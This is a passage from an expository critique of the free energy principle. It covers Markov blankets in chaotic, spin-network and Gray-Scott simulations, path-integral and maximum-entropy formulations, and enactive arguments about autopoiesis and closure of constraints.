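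Friston and colleagues had already limited their claim to behaviour "in expectation", which they compared to the way neuroscientists average a brain's responses to many repetitions of a stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues reply that even if the members of a population maximise fitness on average in a particular environment, a biologist could predict little from this about what any individual does next, because that depends on its history. Both comparisons are fair. An averaged brain response can reveal a real effect, but a neuroscientist can check it against the individual recordings. In the examples with spirals and wandering variables, the same check shows that the average flow misdescribes the motion.

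### Chaotic systems and networks of spins

According to Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Friston responded that linear systems near equilibrium are poor models of life and that the principle is meant for systems far from equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues therefore tested two standard models that are nonlinear and out of equilibrium. Conor Heins, a co-author, had also worked with Friston on blankets in chaotic systems.

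They measured the mutual information that remains between inside and outside once the blanket is known. Unlike the covariance, this measure also detects nonlinear dependence.

The first model consists of two Lorenz systems, each with three variables that move chaotically. The candidate blanket consists of two variables, one from each system, that influence the other system. Friston, Heins and others had earlier found a blanket here after replacing the true density with a bell curve, but did not claim that the true density has one. Aguilera and colleagues instead estimated the density from ten million trajectories, dividing the range of each of the six variables into 25 bins. This gave 244 million cells, far more than the number of trajectories, so sampling error alone might have created a false dependence. To check for this, they ran the same analysis on two Lorenz systems that did not influence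 each other, and got nearly zero. The connected systems gave a clearly positive value, so the candidate blanket does not screen the two systems' remaining variables from each other.

The second model is an Ising network, originally a model of magnets, with six "spins" that each point up or down. At every step one spin updates at random, and the spins connected to it affect which way it is likely to point. No internal spin connects directly to an external one. With six spins, Aguilera and colleagues could calculate the probabilities exactly. When every connection was equally strong in both directions, the network reached equilibrium, produced no entropy and had an exact blanket.

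They then gave the connections random, asymmetric strengths in 10,000 networks for each setting. The networks now produced entropy at steady state, and inside and outside were no longer independent given the blanket. Networks that produced more entropy tended to be further from having a blanket. The effect was strongest near the point where the network switches between order and disorder. This is a problem for the reply that the principle is about systems far from equilibrium, since in this model distance from equilibrium disrupts the blanket. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge, however, that both their models have only six variables and that larger systems might behave differently.

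### Approximate blankets in large systems

Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa had made that argument in a 2022 comment on the work with linear systems. According to Aguilera and colleagues, they assumed that the surprisal is quadratic, as it is for a bell curve, and argued that blankets may appear when a system has many variables and each influences only those nearby.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a defence of the principle against other critics, describes a result of this kind for "soft" blankets, which need not seal off the inside completely. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, which scores zero. As the number of variables grows, the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches one. Dalton Sakthivadivel also proposed a weaker kind of blanket in 2022, for large systems in which most variables do not influence each other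 directly.

The example of the wall and the room shows why a larger boundary can help. Suppose the wall has an outer and an inner layer, and each variable drives the next as before. Once the temperatures of both layers are known, the covariance between the weather and the room is −0.014, a third of its value with a single layer. It is closer to zero partly because the weather and the room are now further apart, and partly because the second layer supplies some of the information about the past that a single temperature lacks.

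It is therefore reasonable to expect short-range influences to produce approximate screening. But this changes the claim, because someone must decide how much dependence to tolerate instead of just checking whether it is zero. The scrambling test requires a similar choice about how much loss of viability to tolerate. A boundary that screens well enough may also have to be so thick that it includes much of what would normally count as the surroundings. And if most regions of a large system have approximate blankets, having one does not help to distinguish an organism from the water around it.

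### Self-replicating chemical spots

In an October preprint, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested both exact and approximate blankets on a simulated system that looks more like a population of organisms. The simulation uses the Gray–Scott model, in which two chemicals react and diffuse across a flat surface. A substrate flows in everywhere at a steady rate, and two molecules of an activator convert a molecule of substrate into a third molecule of activator. The activator slowly decays. Pearson showed in 1993 that this model produces round spots of activator that grow and split in two. When the surface is crowded, the spots compete for substrate and some of them die.

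Pearson identified the spots by their shape and recorded the average activator concentration in each spot's core (representing the internal states), the average in a ring just outside the spot (the external states), and the flow, or flux, of both chemicals across its edge (the blanket). He collected 96,315 such records from 500 snapshots of one long run.

The spots met some of Friston's other requirements, at least loosely. A typical spot moved only 3 per cent of its radius in the time the background chemistry takes to settle, so its boundary was fairly stable. In every record, substrate flowed in and activator flowed out, which resembles a division between sensory and active states. But Pearson points out that this flow pattern is almost guaranteed, because he defined a spot as a region with a lot of activator and little substrate.

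The core and the ring had a correlation of −0.24, which fell to −0.19 when he allowed for the flux. That removes about 38 per cent of the variance they share, and three further sets of simulations, 2,500 runs in all, gave 38 to 40 per cent. The correlation misses any nonlinear dependence, so Pearson also estimated the mutual information, in natural units, or nats:

| What the observer already knows | Dependence between core and ring (nats) |
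|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

For two normally distributed variables, 0.075 nats would correspond to a correlation of about 0.37, and 0.130 nats to about 0.48. Knowing the flux therefore makes the inside more informative about the outside, which is the reverse of what a blanket should do.

### Why flux increases the dependence

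Pearson explains this by treating the flux as a collider, the statistical term for a common effect of two causes. Two dice fall independently, but knowing their total makes them dependent. If the total is 7 and one die shows 2, the other must show 5. Similarly, the flux across a boundary depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides. If the inside is at 0.3 and is known to be 0.1 higher than the outside, the outside must be at 0.2. Knowing the concentration at the boundary itself, which is a state rather than a difference, lowered the dependence by only about a fifth.

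Pearson kept flux as his main test, though it might thus seem an unfair choice of blanket, because switching to whichever variable screens best would mean fitting the blanket after the fact. In any case, neither boundary variable came close to screening the spots.

He tested several more mundane explanations for the dependence, including crowding, age, size and changes that affect the whole surface, but none removed it. After allowing for flux, the correlation was weakest in the youngest third of spots, at about −0.10, and roughly four times as strong in the older ones. A second method of identifying spots gave a weaker correlation in some cases, such as −0.07 when it included spots that touch. Allowing for flux again raised the mutual information, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

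Averaging the concentration over the whole core also does not create a false dependence. If the fine details of the inside and outside were independent given the flux, their averages would be too, provided that the outline of a spot does not depend on those details. A more detailed description of the inside and outside could therefore reveal more dependence but not less. This reasoning does not cover the boundary, where a more detailed description might better screen the inside from the outside.

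### A thicker boundary, and empty disks

Pearson then widened the boundary to a band of the chemical field around each spot (average radius about 21 pixels). He summarised the concentrations in the band and measured how much the core still revealed about a ring beyond it. For comparison, he repeated this with disks of the same size where there was no spot.

| Width of the band (pixels) | 0 (flux only) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
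|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Empty disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

(The true values cannot be negative, so the small negative numbers are errors of estimation. The first value for spots is higher than 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside slightly differently here.)

A band about one radius thick screens the spots almost perfectly, as defenders of approximate blankets would expect, but a thinner band is enough to screen the empty disks. The screening comes from diffusion, which carries influence only gradually from one place to the next. The concentrations in a wide enough band therefore reflect nearly everything that could have passed through it recently. The spots differ only in that their influence reaches about 8 pixels further, so they are, if anything, slightly harder to screen than empty field.

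Pearson therefore claims only that the spots lack a thin blanket at their edge, not that they lack one altogether, and he lists several limits to that result. He tested particular summaries and did not search every possible way of dividing up the field. He compared states at a single instant, although a blanket may more naturally involve history, as it did for the wall. The simulated chemistry is deterministic, whereas Friston's construction assumes random noise. His samples may not represent the stationary density that the theory requires, and he examined only one setting of one model. He also did not test whether a synchronisation map exists.

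The study has a single author, who used an AI model extensively for the code, the numerical analysis and the writing. He says he verified all the results, and the code is public, so other researchers can repeat the test. The result counts against the general claim that short-range forces give every persisting thing a blanket at its boundary. Even if others confirm it, it is much weaker evidence about whether cells have one, because a spot of two chemicals is far simpler than a cell, whose membrane controls what crosses it.

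### A free energy for the spots

Pearson could still calculate a variational free energy for the edge of a spot, although the edge is not a blanket. He treated the concentration in the ring as the hidden cause and the flux as the data, and fitted bell curves to the relations between them. For the "belief", he used the outside concentration that a statistical fit predicted from the core.

He followed this quantity through 689 divisions. On average, it rose as a spot approached division, dropped when the spot split, and rose again in the daughters. It consists almost entirely of the surprisal of the flux, although it behaves as one might hope a measure of how an organism is doing would behave. The divergence between belief and posterior, the part that concerns inference, had a median of only 0.01 nats. A spot about to divide has a high free energy mainly because its flux is unusual for a spot.

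Pearson got nearly the same curve from a much simpler measure, the average squared difference between each spot's concentration profile and that of the average spot. This measure involves no probabilistic model and no beliefs. The two averaged curves had a correlation of 0.93. For individual records the correlation was 0.86, and it fell to 0.71 after he allowed for spot size.

Pearson could not calculate the thermodynamic counterpart without changing the model. The reaction that makes new activator runs in only one direction, so local detailed balance would make its entropy production infinite. Adding a reverse reaction with a small rate k would make it finite, but the result grows as −ln k as k shrinks, and the behaviour of the spots does not determine k. The variational free energy has a definite value for the same spots because it depends only on the probabilities that Pearson fitted to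 them. The equations that govern the chemicals contain neither those probabilities nor the averages he took over the core and the ring.

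## Systems that grow, rebuild themselves and die, 2021 to 2026

Friston's argument from steady states needs a stationary density as well as a boundary. An animal that develops does not have a stationary density, because the probabilities of its states keep changing throughout its life. The tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar, grows from about a milligram at hatching to about ten grams in less than three weeks. If it grew by the same percentage every day for 18 days, it would weigh less than 100 milligrams throughout the first nine days and more throughout the last nine, so histograms of its weight for the two periods would not overlap. It then turns into a pupa, in which much of the caterpillar's body breaks down while wings and new eyes and legs develop. The adult hawkmoth emerges a few weeks later and soon dies.

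### Life cycles and histories

A population of insects can have a stationary density even though no single insect does. Suppose that in a laboratory colony each insect spends 18 days as a caterpillar, 20 as a pupa and 14 as a moth (leaving out the eggs), and caterpillars hatch as fast as moths die. At any moment about 35 per cent of the colony are caterpillars, 38 per cent pupae and 27 per cent moths. The surprisals of the three stages are 1.06, 0.96 and 1.31, so an insect that leaves its pupa moves to a less probable state. This doesn't contradict the steady-state identity, because a constant current of insects passes through the stages. But the current is what turns pupae into moths, and the descent of the surprisal opposes that change.

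In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) call the non-equilibrium steady state an interesting model of biological rhythms. It suits a heartbeat, which repeats about once a second for decades. It suits a hornworm's development less well, because the hornworm goes through its stages once and does not return to the first.

Even if an animal could settle into a stationary density, it would have to live long enough to do so. Within three hours, only a quarter of one per cent of the water bath's initial departure remains. But if a childhood illness disturbs some feature of a person's body, and the body makes up 2 per cent of the remaining difference each year, 30 per cent of the difference remains after 60 years. The stationary density would describe such people only after several centuries, so it can't be used to explain how they stay alive.

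A stronger version of the objection is that organisms can't be ergodic because they could never visit all the states open to them. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins with 200 amino acids, and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that the universe would not make them all in 10³⁹ times its lifetime. This is a good reason not to assume ergodicity over every arrangement of molecules, but a weaker objection to a stationary density for body temperature, which only requires temperatures to recur.

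In *Laying down a forking path* (2022), Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer based the objection on history. They defend the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that treats minds as activities of living bodies in their surroundings. On this approach, an adaptive agent alters the parameters and constraints of its own interaction with the environment. Over a lifetime this can change which variables matter and even the laws that relate them. A hungry caterpillar bites a leaf, for example, but the hawkmoth it becomes has a long tube for drinking nectar instead of chewing jaws, and lays eggs on the same leaf. Di Paolo and colleagues limit the objection to the principle as it stood in 2022, and say they have not proved that the principle cannot be extended to such cases.

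### Probabilities for whole paths

Ramstead and colleagues reply that the principle in its most general form needs no steady state. They add that even at steady state the drift has a path-dependent part, the solenoidal flow. But Di Paolo and colleagues use "path dependence" to mean that past events permanently change what can happen later. The dish with a sideways force has only the first kind of path dependence. The work done on the bead depends on its route, but after five seconds less than 1 per cent of its initial displacement remains on average.

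The first part of the reply is stronger. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, assign probabilities to whole trajectories instead of momentary states. The simplest version starts from the equation for random motion. Over a short time Δt, the system moves by f Δt on average, with a variance of 2ΓΔt, so the probability of a displacement Δx is proportional to

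exp[−(Δx − f Δt)² / 4ΓΔt].

A path is a series of such steps. Its probability is the product of theirs, so the exponents add up. As the steps get shorter, their sum becomes the action,

A = ∫ (ẋ − f)² / 4Γ dt,

where ẋ is the velocity at which the system actually moves. The probability of the path is proportional to e^(−A), so the action is the path's surprisal, apart from a constant. A square can't be negative, so the least possible action is zero, and a path has zero action only if ẋ equals f throughout. The likeliest path is therefore the one that follows the drift.

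For example, suppose a living person's temperature returns towards 37 °C at 2 degrees an hour for every degree of departure, and Γ is 0.01. If the person dies in a room at 20 °C, the temperature drifts towards 20 °C at an hourly rate of 5 per cent of the remaining difference. The living body's most likely path stays at 37 °C, the corpse's falls to 29.3 °C in 12 hours, and both have an action of zero. If the corpse stayed at 37 °C for those 12 hours, the action would be 217.

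Least action therefore holds for a corpse as well as for a living person, which is how the path version avoids the objection about growth and death. But the path version doesn't use the steady-state version's starting premise, that an organism keeps to certain states, so its conclusion can't be a consequence of persistence.

The calculation also doesn't cover the moment of death, when one drift replaces the other. Friston and colleagues assume that the drift stays the same over the period they study, and treat slow changes separately. A modeller can write the same integral with a drift that changes over time, but must then specify the change. Alternatively, the modeller can add variables for the heart, the blood and everything else that fails, so that a single drift covers both life and death. Metamorphosis can be modelled in either of these ways too.

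### Likeliest paths and actual ones

The path a noisy system takes is almost always very different from its most likely path. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but the probability of that sequence is only about 7 × 10⁻²³, and nearly all actual sequences have around 60 heads. Similarly, each step of a noisy path adds 1/2 to the action on average, however short the step, so a path of 1,000 steps has an average action of 500.

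Friston and colleagues interpret the most likely path in two ways, as the average of many repetitions or as the path of something so large that the noise in its parts averages out. They call things of the second type "conservative particles" and conclude that these always follow paths of least action. This is true by construction, since without noise nothing can depart from the drift.

They also replace the sudden kicks in the equation above with smoother noise, so they can describe a short piece of path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at one instant. If the first three are 3, 2 and 4, the position a tenth of a second later is about 3 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 3.22. Their equations for these quantities are exact when the drift is linear, but accurate only over short times when it isn't.

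For sudden kicks, a footnote in the same paper gives an action with an extra term, half the divergence of the drift. This term matters when comparing how likely a system is to stay within a narrow band around different paths. Suppose a particle has drift −x³ and Γ = 1. Resting at 0 follows the drift exactly and has an action of 0. Away from 0, the drift squeezes neighbouring paths together, which makes the extra term −1.5x². Staying near 1.19 for one unit of time therefore contributes 0.71 from the departure term and −2.12 from the extra term, a total of −1.41. The particle is about four times as likely to stay in a narrow band around 1.19 as in one around 0, even though noise must constantly counteract the drift at 1.19. The rule that the likeliest path follows the drift is safe when the drift is linear or the noise is weak.

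### A boundary in time

Paths also solve one of the problems with Markov blankets. In the example of the outdoors, the wall and the room, the wall's present temperature was not a blanket, but its whole history was. The action shows why:

A = ¼ ∫ [(η̇ + η)² + (ḃ − η + b)² + (μ̇ − b + μ)²] dt.

No term contains both the outdoor temperature η and the room temperature μ. Given the wall's whole history, b, the probability splits into one factor for the outdoors and another for the room, so the two histories are independent if their starting temperatures are. The same reasoning works when no variable's drift depends on both the inside and the outside and the sources of noise are separate, as Friston and colleagues require. It needs neither symmetry between influences nor fine tuning. But if the room also warmed the wall, the wall's term would contain both η and μ, and the outdoor and room histories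 would no longer be independent given the wall's.

In the path theory, a system's history can also encode beliefs. The room's most likely path satisfies μ̇ = b − μ, so if the room is at 2 degrees and warming by 1 degree an hour, the wall must be at 3. An analyst who knows the room's most likely path can therefore work out the wall's whole history, and from that the probabilities of different outdoor temperatures. In this sense the room's path encodes a belief about the weather. The path theory includes this room, which the steady-state theory excluded because it lacked an exact blanket.

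This pairing requires each internal path to correspond to only one belief about the outside. Friston and colleagues argue that many of the possible maps between paths in nonlinear systems have this property, but they don't prove that a given organism's map does. Instead, they include the property in their definition of a "particle", so the theory doesn't cover systems without it.

They then sort particles into kinds. The room is "inert" because it has no active states and so cannot affect the wall. They say that nobody could observe whether an inert particle minimises free energy, and they restrict any claims about minds to active particles. They call an active particle "strange" if its active states influence its internal states only through its senses. An insect whose nervous system received no direct signal from its wings, and had to work out their movement from the air flowing past, would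 be an example. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange particles may be a suitable model of sentient behaviour.

For conservative particles with active states, the action of internal and active paths can also take the form of an "expected free energy". This is the expected surprisal of the particle's sensations along a path minus the expected information gain. Suppose a moth can fly straight to a flower, with an expected surprisal of 2 and no information gain, or take a detour, with an expected surprisal of 2.3, that reveals which of two equally likely flowers has nectar. The detour gains 0.69, so its expected free energy is 1.61 and it is the more likely route. However, the surprisal values depend on which sensory histories are characteristic of moths, and the formula does not supply those probabilities.

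Ramstead and colleagues call the path version more minimalistic than the steady-state results, and write that it gives no information about the specific form of the flow. A whole class of trajectories can minimise the free energy equally well. Dropping the stationary density therefore removes the assumption that organisms violate, but it also removes the landscape that was supposed to show where an organism would go.

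### Maximum entropy and its constraints

Friston's collaborators have tried to ground the free energy principle more firmly in Jaynes's method of maximising entropy. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) use the name Bayesian mechanics for the theory of systems that appear to hold beliefs, which they say unites the free energy principle with maximum entropy under constraints. *Towards a Geometry and Analysis for Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) goes further and aims to show that constrained maximum entropy is an equivalent way of expressing the free energy principle.

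The core of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose a scientist wants the density p(x) with the highest entropy, −∫ p ln p dx, and knows only that some function J(x) has the average value C. If the scientist adds a little probability at x, the entropy changes in proportion to −ln p(x), less a constant, and the average of J changes in proportion to J(x). At the maximum these changes must balance for every x, so

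−ln p(x) = λJ(x) + constant,

where λ is a number chosen to give the right average. The surprisal is thus the constraint function, apart from its scale and a constant. If J is the squared departure of the water bath's temperature from 37 °C, and C is 1, then λ is 1/2 and the constant is 0.92. This gives the bath's bell curve again.

Physicists also apply entropy maximisation to paths, and call this maximum calibre. If each step must have mean f Δt and variance 2ΓΔt, the entropy is highest when the steps follow a bell curve. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of the whole path, with the action in the exponent. The corpse and the hornworm therefore also have maximum-entropy descriptions.

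Ramstead and colleagues present the two principles as opposite points of view. The free energy principle concerns a system's beliefs about its surroundings, while maximum entropy concerns an outside observer's beliefs about the system. This makes the theory easier to connect with ordinary statistical physics but gives no new reason for anything to persist, because every density maximises entropy under some constraint. One can always choose J to be the density's own surprisal. The interesting task is to find the constraint by other means, and Kapustin's conduction model showed that this can require solving the problem first.

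In a December 2025 version of their 2022 paper, Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel mainly recommend the principle as a modelling method. It lets a scientist describe coupled objects with a probabilistic model of how they depend on each other, which can be easier than solving all the equations of motion. They call the account of inference a "useful explanatory fiction", and accept that an object can conform to the principle without literally inferring anything. On this view, a developing insect poses no special difficulty, because the scientist can write a new model for each stage.

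### Boundaries that move

A fixed division into internal, boundary and external variables is also awkward for anything that exchanges matter with its surroundings. An oxygen molecule is outside a cell, then in its membrane, then inside it. In 2025 Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead described an algorithm that tracks such changes. It uses the recorded movements of many small components to estimate whether each one, at each moment, belongs to the inside of an object, its boundary or its surroundings. At the same time, it estimates the rules that govern the behaviour of the whole object.

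One of their examples was a burning fuse. As the flame moves along it, each stretch starts outside the burning region, becomes part of it and is then left behind. If the labels can move, even a candle flame, which Friston had excluded in 2013, can keep a boundary while its material is replaced.

Moving labels are an improvement for organisms because matter passes through them, as it does through a flame. However, the algorithm identifies an object from regularities in its motion, whatever causes them. It can therefore identify the flame on a fuse, even though the flame does nothing to make more fuse and goes out when the fuse ends. In the hornworm, moving labels could follow molecules from the caterpillar's tissues into the wings, but the rules for a crawling caterpillar would not describe a flying moth.

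### Parts that make each other

Enactive critics think that a theory of organisms should begin with this making of parts, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named autopoiesis, or self-production. Di Paolo and colleagues define an autopoietic system as a network of biochemical processes that regenerates the relations between those processes and sets itself apart from its surroundings as a distinct unit.

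Friston claimed in 2013 that autopoiesis follows from his analysis. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that he never checked the definition of autopoiesis and relied on a broad analogy between a steady state and a living body that keeps its structure. The example of the three beads on springs supports their objection, because the beads have a steady state and an exact Markov blanket but don't produce one another or the springs.

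Di Paolo and colleagues also notice that Friston's argument resembles a 1962 thought experiment by Ashby. Ashby proposed letting a large system settle, dividing it in two, and calling one part the organism and the other the environment. The "organism" would be remarkably good at surviving disturbances from its "environment". An observer draws the boundary in that procedure, whereas an autopoietic system produces its own.

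Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio made the idea of self-production more exact in 2015 with the concept of closure of constraints. They define a constraint as something that affects a process but stays unchanged while the process runs. An enzyme may join two molecules in a tenth of a second and come out unchanged, so it constrains that reaction, but over days it breaks down and the cell has to replace it. A set of constraints has closure if each one depends on another in the set for its upkeep and helps maintain another.

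A simplified cell has three such constraints:

| Constraint | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Stops enzymes, ribosomes and their raw materials from drifting away | Enzymes that make membrane lipids |
| Lipid-making enzymes | Turn raw materials into membrane lipids | Ribosomes, which make proteins |
| Ribosomes | Link amino acids into proteins, including these enzymes | The membrane, which keeps their parts together |

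If an enzyme makes ten lipid molecules a second and lasts a day, it makes 864,000 before it breaks down. The membrane outlasts any of its lipids, and the cell outlasts any of its enzymes, because each kind of part supports the production of another. Despite this closure, the cell is open to matter and energy, and it needs food throughout its life.

A candle flame only partly maintains itself. Its heat melts the wax and keeps the fuel flowing up the wick, but it does not make a wick or replace the wax.

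The constraints in this table differ from those in Jaynes's method. For Jaynes, a constraint is an average that a density must match, such as a mean squared departure of 1. For Montévil and Mossio, it is a piece of matter, such as a membrane, that affects what other matter does. An equivalence between free energy and constrained entropy therefore does not show that the free energy principle already includes closure.

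A density can't show closure either. Suppose two artificial cells contain the same enzymes and membranes, in amounts that fluctuate in the same way. One makes its own enzymes, while a technician adds enzymes to the other as fast as it loses them. The two cells can have the same stationary density, and therefore the same surprisal for every amount. If the technician stops and the enzymes have a half-life of 12 hours, only a sixteenth remain in the second cell after two days, while the first keeps replacing its enzymes as long as it has food.

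Closure also doesn't need a stationary density. A bacterium with plenty of food may double its membrane, enzymes and ribosomes every half-hour. None of the amounts is steady, yet each constraint still depends on the others. (A modeller could recover a steady state here by using concentrations, but this would not work for a hornworm, whose composition also changes.)

Di Paolo and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle neglect the distinction between a system's structure and its organisation. Structure is the system's actual parts and their arrangement, while organisation is the set of relations that make it the kind of system it is. Metamorphosis transforms the hornworm's structure but preserves its organisation, because living cells in the caterpillar, pupa and moth all keep making their membranes and enzymes. A stationary density over weights, shapes and temperatures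 describes structure, so it fails during metamorphosis even though the organisation persists.

The philosopher Kate Nave similarly argues that living systems persist by remaking their parts, not by holding variables fixed. A winged snowflake that Friston and his colleagues imagined in 2006 shows the difference. It could fly to colder air whenever it was about to melt, so it would regulate its temperature and last longer than ordinary snowflakes. But it could not regrow a wing that broke off. A cell regulates itself with machinery that it keeps rebuilding.

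However, closure does not guarantee persistence, which also depends on rates that the definition leaves out. If a cell loses 10 per cent of its lipids every hour and makes only half as many, its membrane shrinks even though every part still has something that makes it. Closure is not necessary for persistence either, since a boulder persists without it. Closure therefore describes one way of persisting, which organisms share. It is also a claim about mechanism, which experimenters can test by removing a part and seeing which others fail.

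### Variables that do not exist yet

The path version still needs a list of variables before it can assign probabilities. For a hornworm, the list would have to include wing angle, although a newly hatched caterpillar has no wings. In 2012 Giuseppe Longo, Montévil and Kauffman argued that nobody can state in advance the space of possibilities for biological evolution, because new traits create new relevant variables. In 2025 Chollat-Namy and Montévil raised this kind of objection to the free energy principle's predefined state spaces.

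A physicist can answer that every wing is an arrangement of atoms. The possible positions and velocities of all the atoms in a sealed greenhouse form a state space that is fixed from the start, and each stage of the insect is a region within it. This is correct, and the path formula would apply to the atoms. But a list of atomic positions does not show which combinations will later count as a wing, or which atoms belong to the insect. To follow the insect, someone has to choose the relevant variables, usually after seeing the adult moth.

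This objection is much stronger for evolution than for metamorphosis. Many hornworms have already turned into hawkmoths, so an entomologist can include wings in a model of a caterpillar from the beginning. For the first insect lineage to evolve wings, no earlier record could have supplied the variable or its probabilities. Metamorphosis therefore rules out a fixed density for one insect but not a fixed list of variables, while evolution makes even that list doubtful.

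### Combining probabilities and production

Some defenders of the free energy principle claim that it already contains the theory of autopoiesis. Di Paolo and colleagues quote one statement that the principle "subsumes autopoiesis" and another that it in a sense supersedes or absorbs the classical theory. The two artificial cells are a counterexample, because they can have the same probabilities even though only one makes its own enzymes.

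Others want to supplement the principle. Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese suggested in 2017 that its mathematics does not contain autopoiesis or adaptivity, and that biologists should impose them as further conditions. Di Paolo and colleagues group this proposal with later work by Thomas van Es and Kirchhoff, which also uses enactive ideas to fill gaps in the principle. This approach is more plausible because it explains why a pebble can satisfy the statistical conditions without being alive. It also means that the added conditions are what distinguish organisms from pebbles.

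In October 2026 Guénin-Carlut proposed reconciling the approaches through two complementary principles. In the example of the artificial cells, the reactions that make lipids and enzymes determine the drift, including what happens when the technician stops. Once the drift and the noise are known, the path formula gives the probability of each history, such as a chance shortage of enzymes that lasts three hours. But the formula applies equally well to both cells, so only the reactions explain why one survives.

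## Whether persistence explains optimisation or only permits the description

Many defenders of the free energy principle now present it as a method for building models, but some writers still present it as the reason that things last. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025), for example, calls free energy minimisation "a physical necessity" for any system that persists as a distinguishable entity. Leaving out the boundary, the argument from persistence to optimisation has four steps:

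1. The system persists.
2. So it is usually in probable states.
3. So its motion descends its surprisal.
4. So it optimises something.

### Testing the steps

Step 2 presupposes a stationary density, which the hornworm does not have. Even for a system that has one, the step is ambiguous. If it means only that the system is usually in the states it usually occupies, it is true of every system by definition. If it means that some of the system's states are much more probable than others, it does not follow from persistence. A molecule of air in a sealed jar stays there as long as the jar lasts, but is equally likely to be anywhere inside.

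The same molecule is a counterexample to step 3. Its surprisal is the same throughout the jar, so it has no slope to descend, and it stays only because the walls stop it from leaving. Where surprisal does have a slope, the drift descends it if the noise is uniform. But the noise then restores as much surprisal as the drift removes, as in the example of the two beads in water. Step 3 is therefore true only of the drift, and only in some persisting systems.

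If the first three steps hold, step 4 holds too, but only in the sense of optimising by description. Suppose one heater keeps a room at 20 °C with a standard deviation of one degree, while a faulty heater in another room allows a standard deviation of ten degrees. The average surprisals, each computed from the room's own density, are 1.42 and 3.72. Yet the drift descends the room's own surprisal just as exactly in the second room as in the first. With uniform noise, every heater passes this test, however bad it is, provided that the temperature settles into a stationary density.

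The claim that a body descends its surprisal can be false only if the probability density comes from something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. A doctor might use the temperatures of healthy people, normally distributed with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. At the start of a fever, the patient's brain raises its target temperature, and the patient shivers until the body warms from 37 °C to, say, 39 °C. This raises the surprisal by 12.5 nats, so the claim is false here. A defender could instead use the temperatures of people with the same infection, which would make 39 °C probable and the claim true. But that density comes from observing how infected bodies behave, so it can't explain their behaviour.

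Philosophers of science have a standard example of this mistake. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. Anyone who knows the sun's angle can calculate the pole's height from its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, one can calculate the drift from the surprisal, given the noise and the solenoidal flow, but the surprisal does not explain the drift, because the drift and the noise produced the density from which the surprisal is calculated.

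### Boundaries in the model and boundaries in the world

Friston's full argument adds a Markov blanket, and critics have asked whether the blanket is a feature of the world or of the scientist's model. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it in the 1980s for networks of random variables.

Suppose a burglary or an earth tremor can set off an alarm, and a neighbour phones when she hears it. Someone who knows whether the alarm rang and whether there was a tremor learns nothing more about the burglary from the neighbour's call. The Markov blanket of the burglary therefore consists of the alarm and the tremor. The tremor belongs to it because it is the other possible cause of the alarm, not because it physically surrounds the burglary. If the modeller leaves tremors out of the network, the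 blanket shrinks to the alarm alone, even though the physical situation is the same.

Bruineberg and colleagues call this a Pearl blanket. They use "Friston blanket" for a physical boundary such as a cell membrane, and argue that researchers conflate the two. In one of their examples, a 2018 paper, Micah Allen and Friston write that a boundary "can be described as" a Markov blanket, and on the next page that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". The mathematics of Pearl blankets supports only the claim about description. The claim about existence needs further premises about the physical world, and the philosophical case for it rests on those premises.

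Bruineberg and colleagues find the same slide in Friston's simulated soup. To decide which particles influenced which, Friston counted only electrochemical interactions and ignored the forces with which the particles pushed and pulled each other. They see no justification for this choice, which is the modeller's and not a property of the soup. They point out that a blanket cannot determine what is inside and what is outside, because one can look for it only after labelling some variables as internal.

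Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) object in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that the blanket is a device for extending Bayesian inference to every subject. Once a modeller has drawn a blanket around a thing, they can describe whatever it does as inference. Raja and colleagues add that active inference, Friston's theory of how organisms perceive and act by lowering free energy, presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. A modeller who already knows that frogs catch flies can draw the boundary at the frog's eyes and tongue and interpret each catch as a fall in free energy. Because the modeller used the frog's success to choose the boundary, the model does not explain that success.

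In *One person's modus ponens*, Maxwell Ramstead replies that the argument is valid but has a flawed premise, and that later work supplies an answer. The algorithm he and Jeff Beck describe in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection* (2025) answers part of the complaint, since it finds boundaries in recorded movements without anyone choosing the object beforehand. But it labels the parts of both a simulated cell and Newton's cradle, a row of swinging steel balls, so finding a boundary this way is no evidence that the thing inside it infers anything.

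### Models that scientists use and models that organisms use

van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, asks whether organisms themselves use the models in this literature or whether only scientists do. He argues that they are scientists' tools. With Inês Hipólito, in *Free-Energy Principle, Computationalism and Realism* (2020), he goes further and calls the alternative "unwarranted and conceptually incoherent".

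Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, reply that a model can describe something real without matching it literally. They are right that a mismatch alone proves little. Astronomers treat planets as points, which is false, and still describe real orbits. But astronomers can check an orbit by observing the planet, and attributing a belief to an organism requires a comparable check. The rat's behaviour provides one, because it stopped running to the feeder when the tone no longer signalled food.

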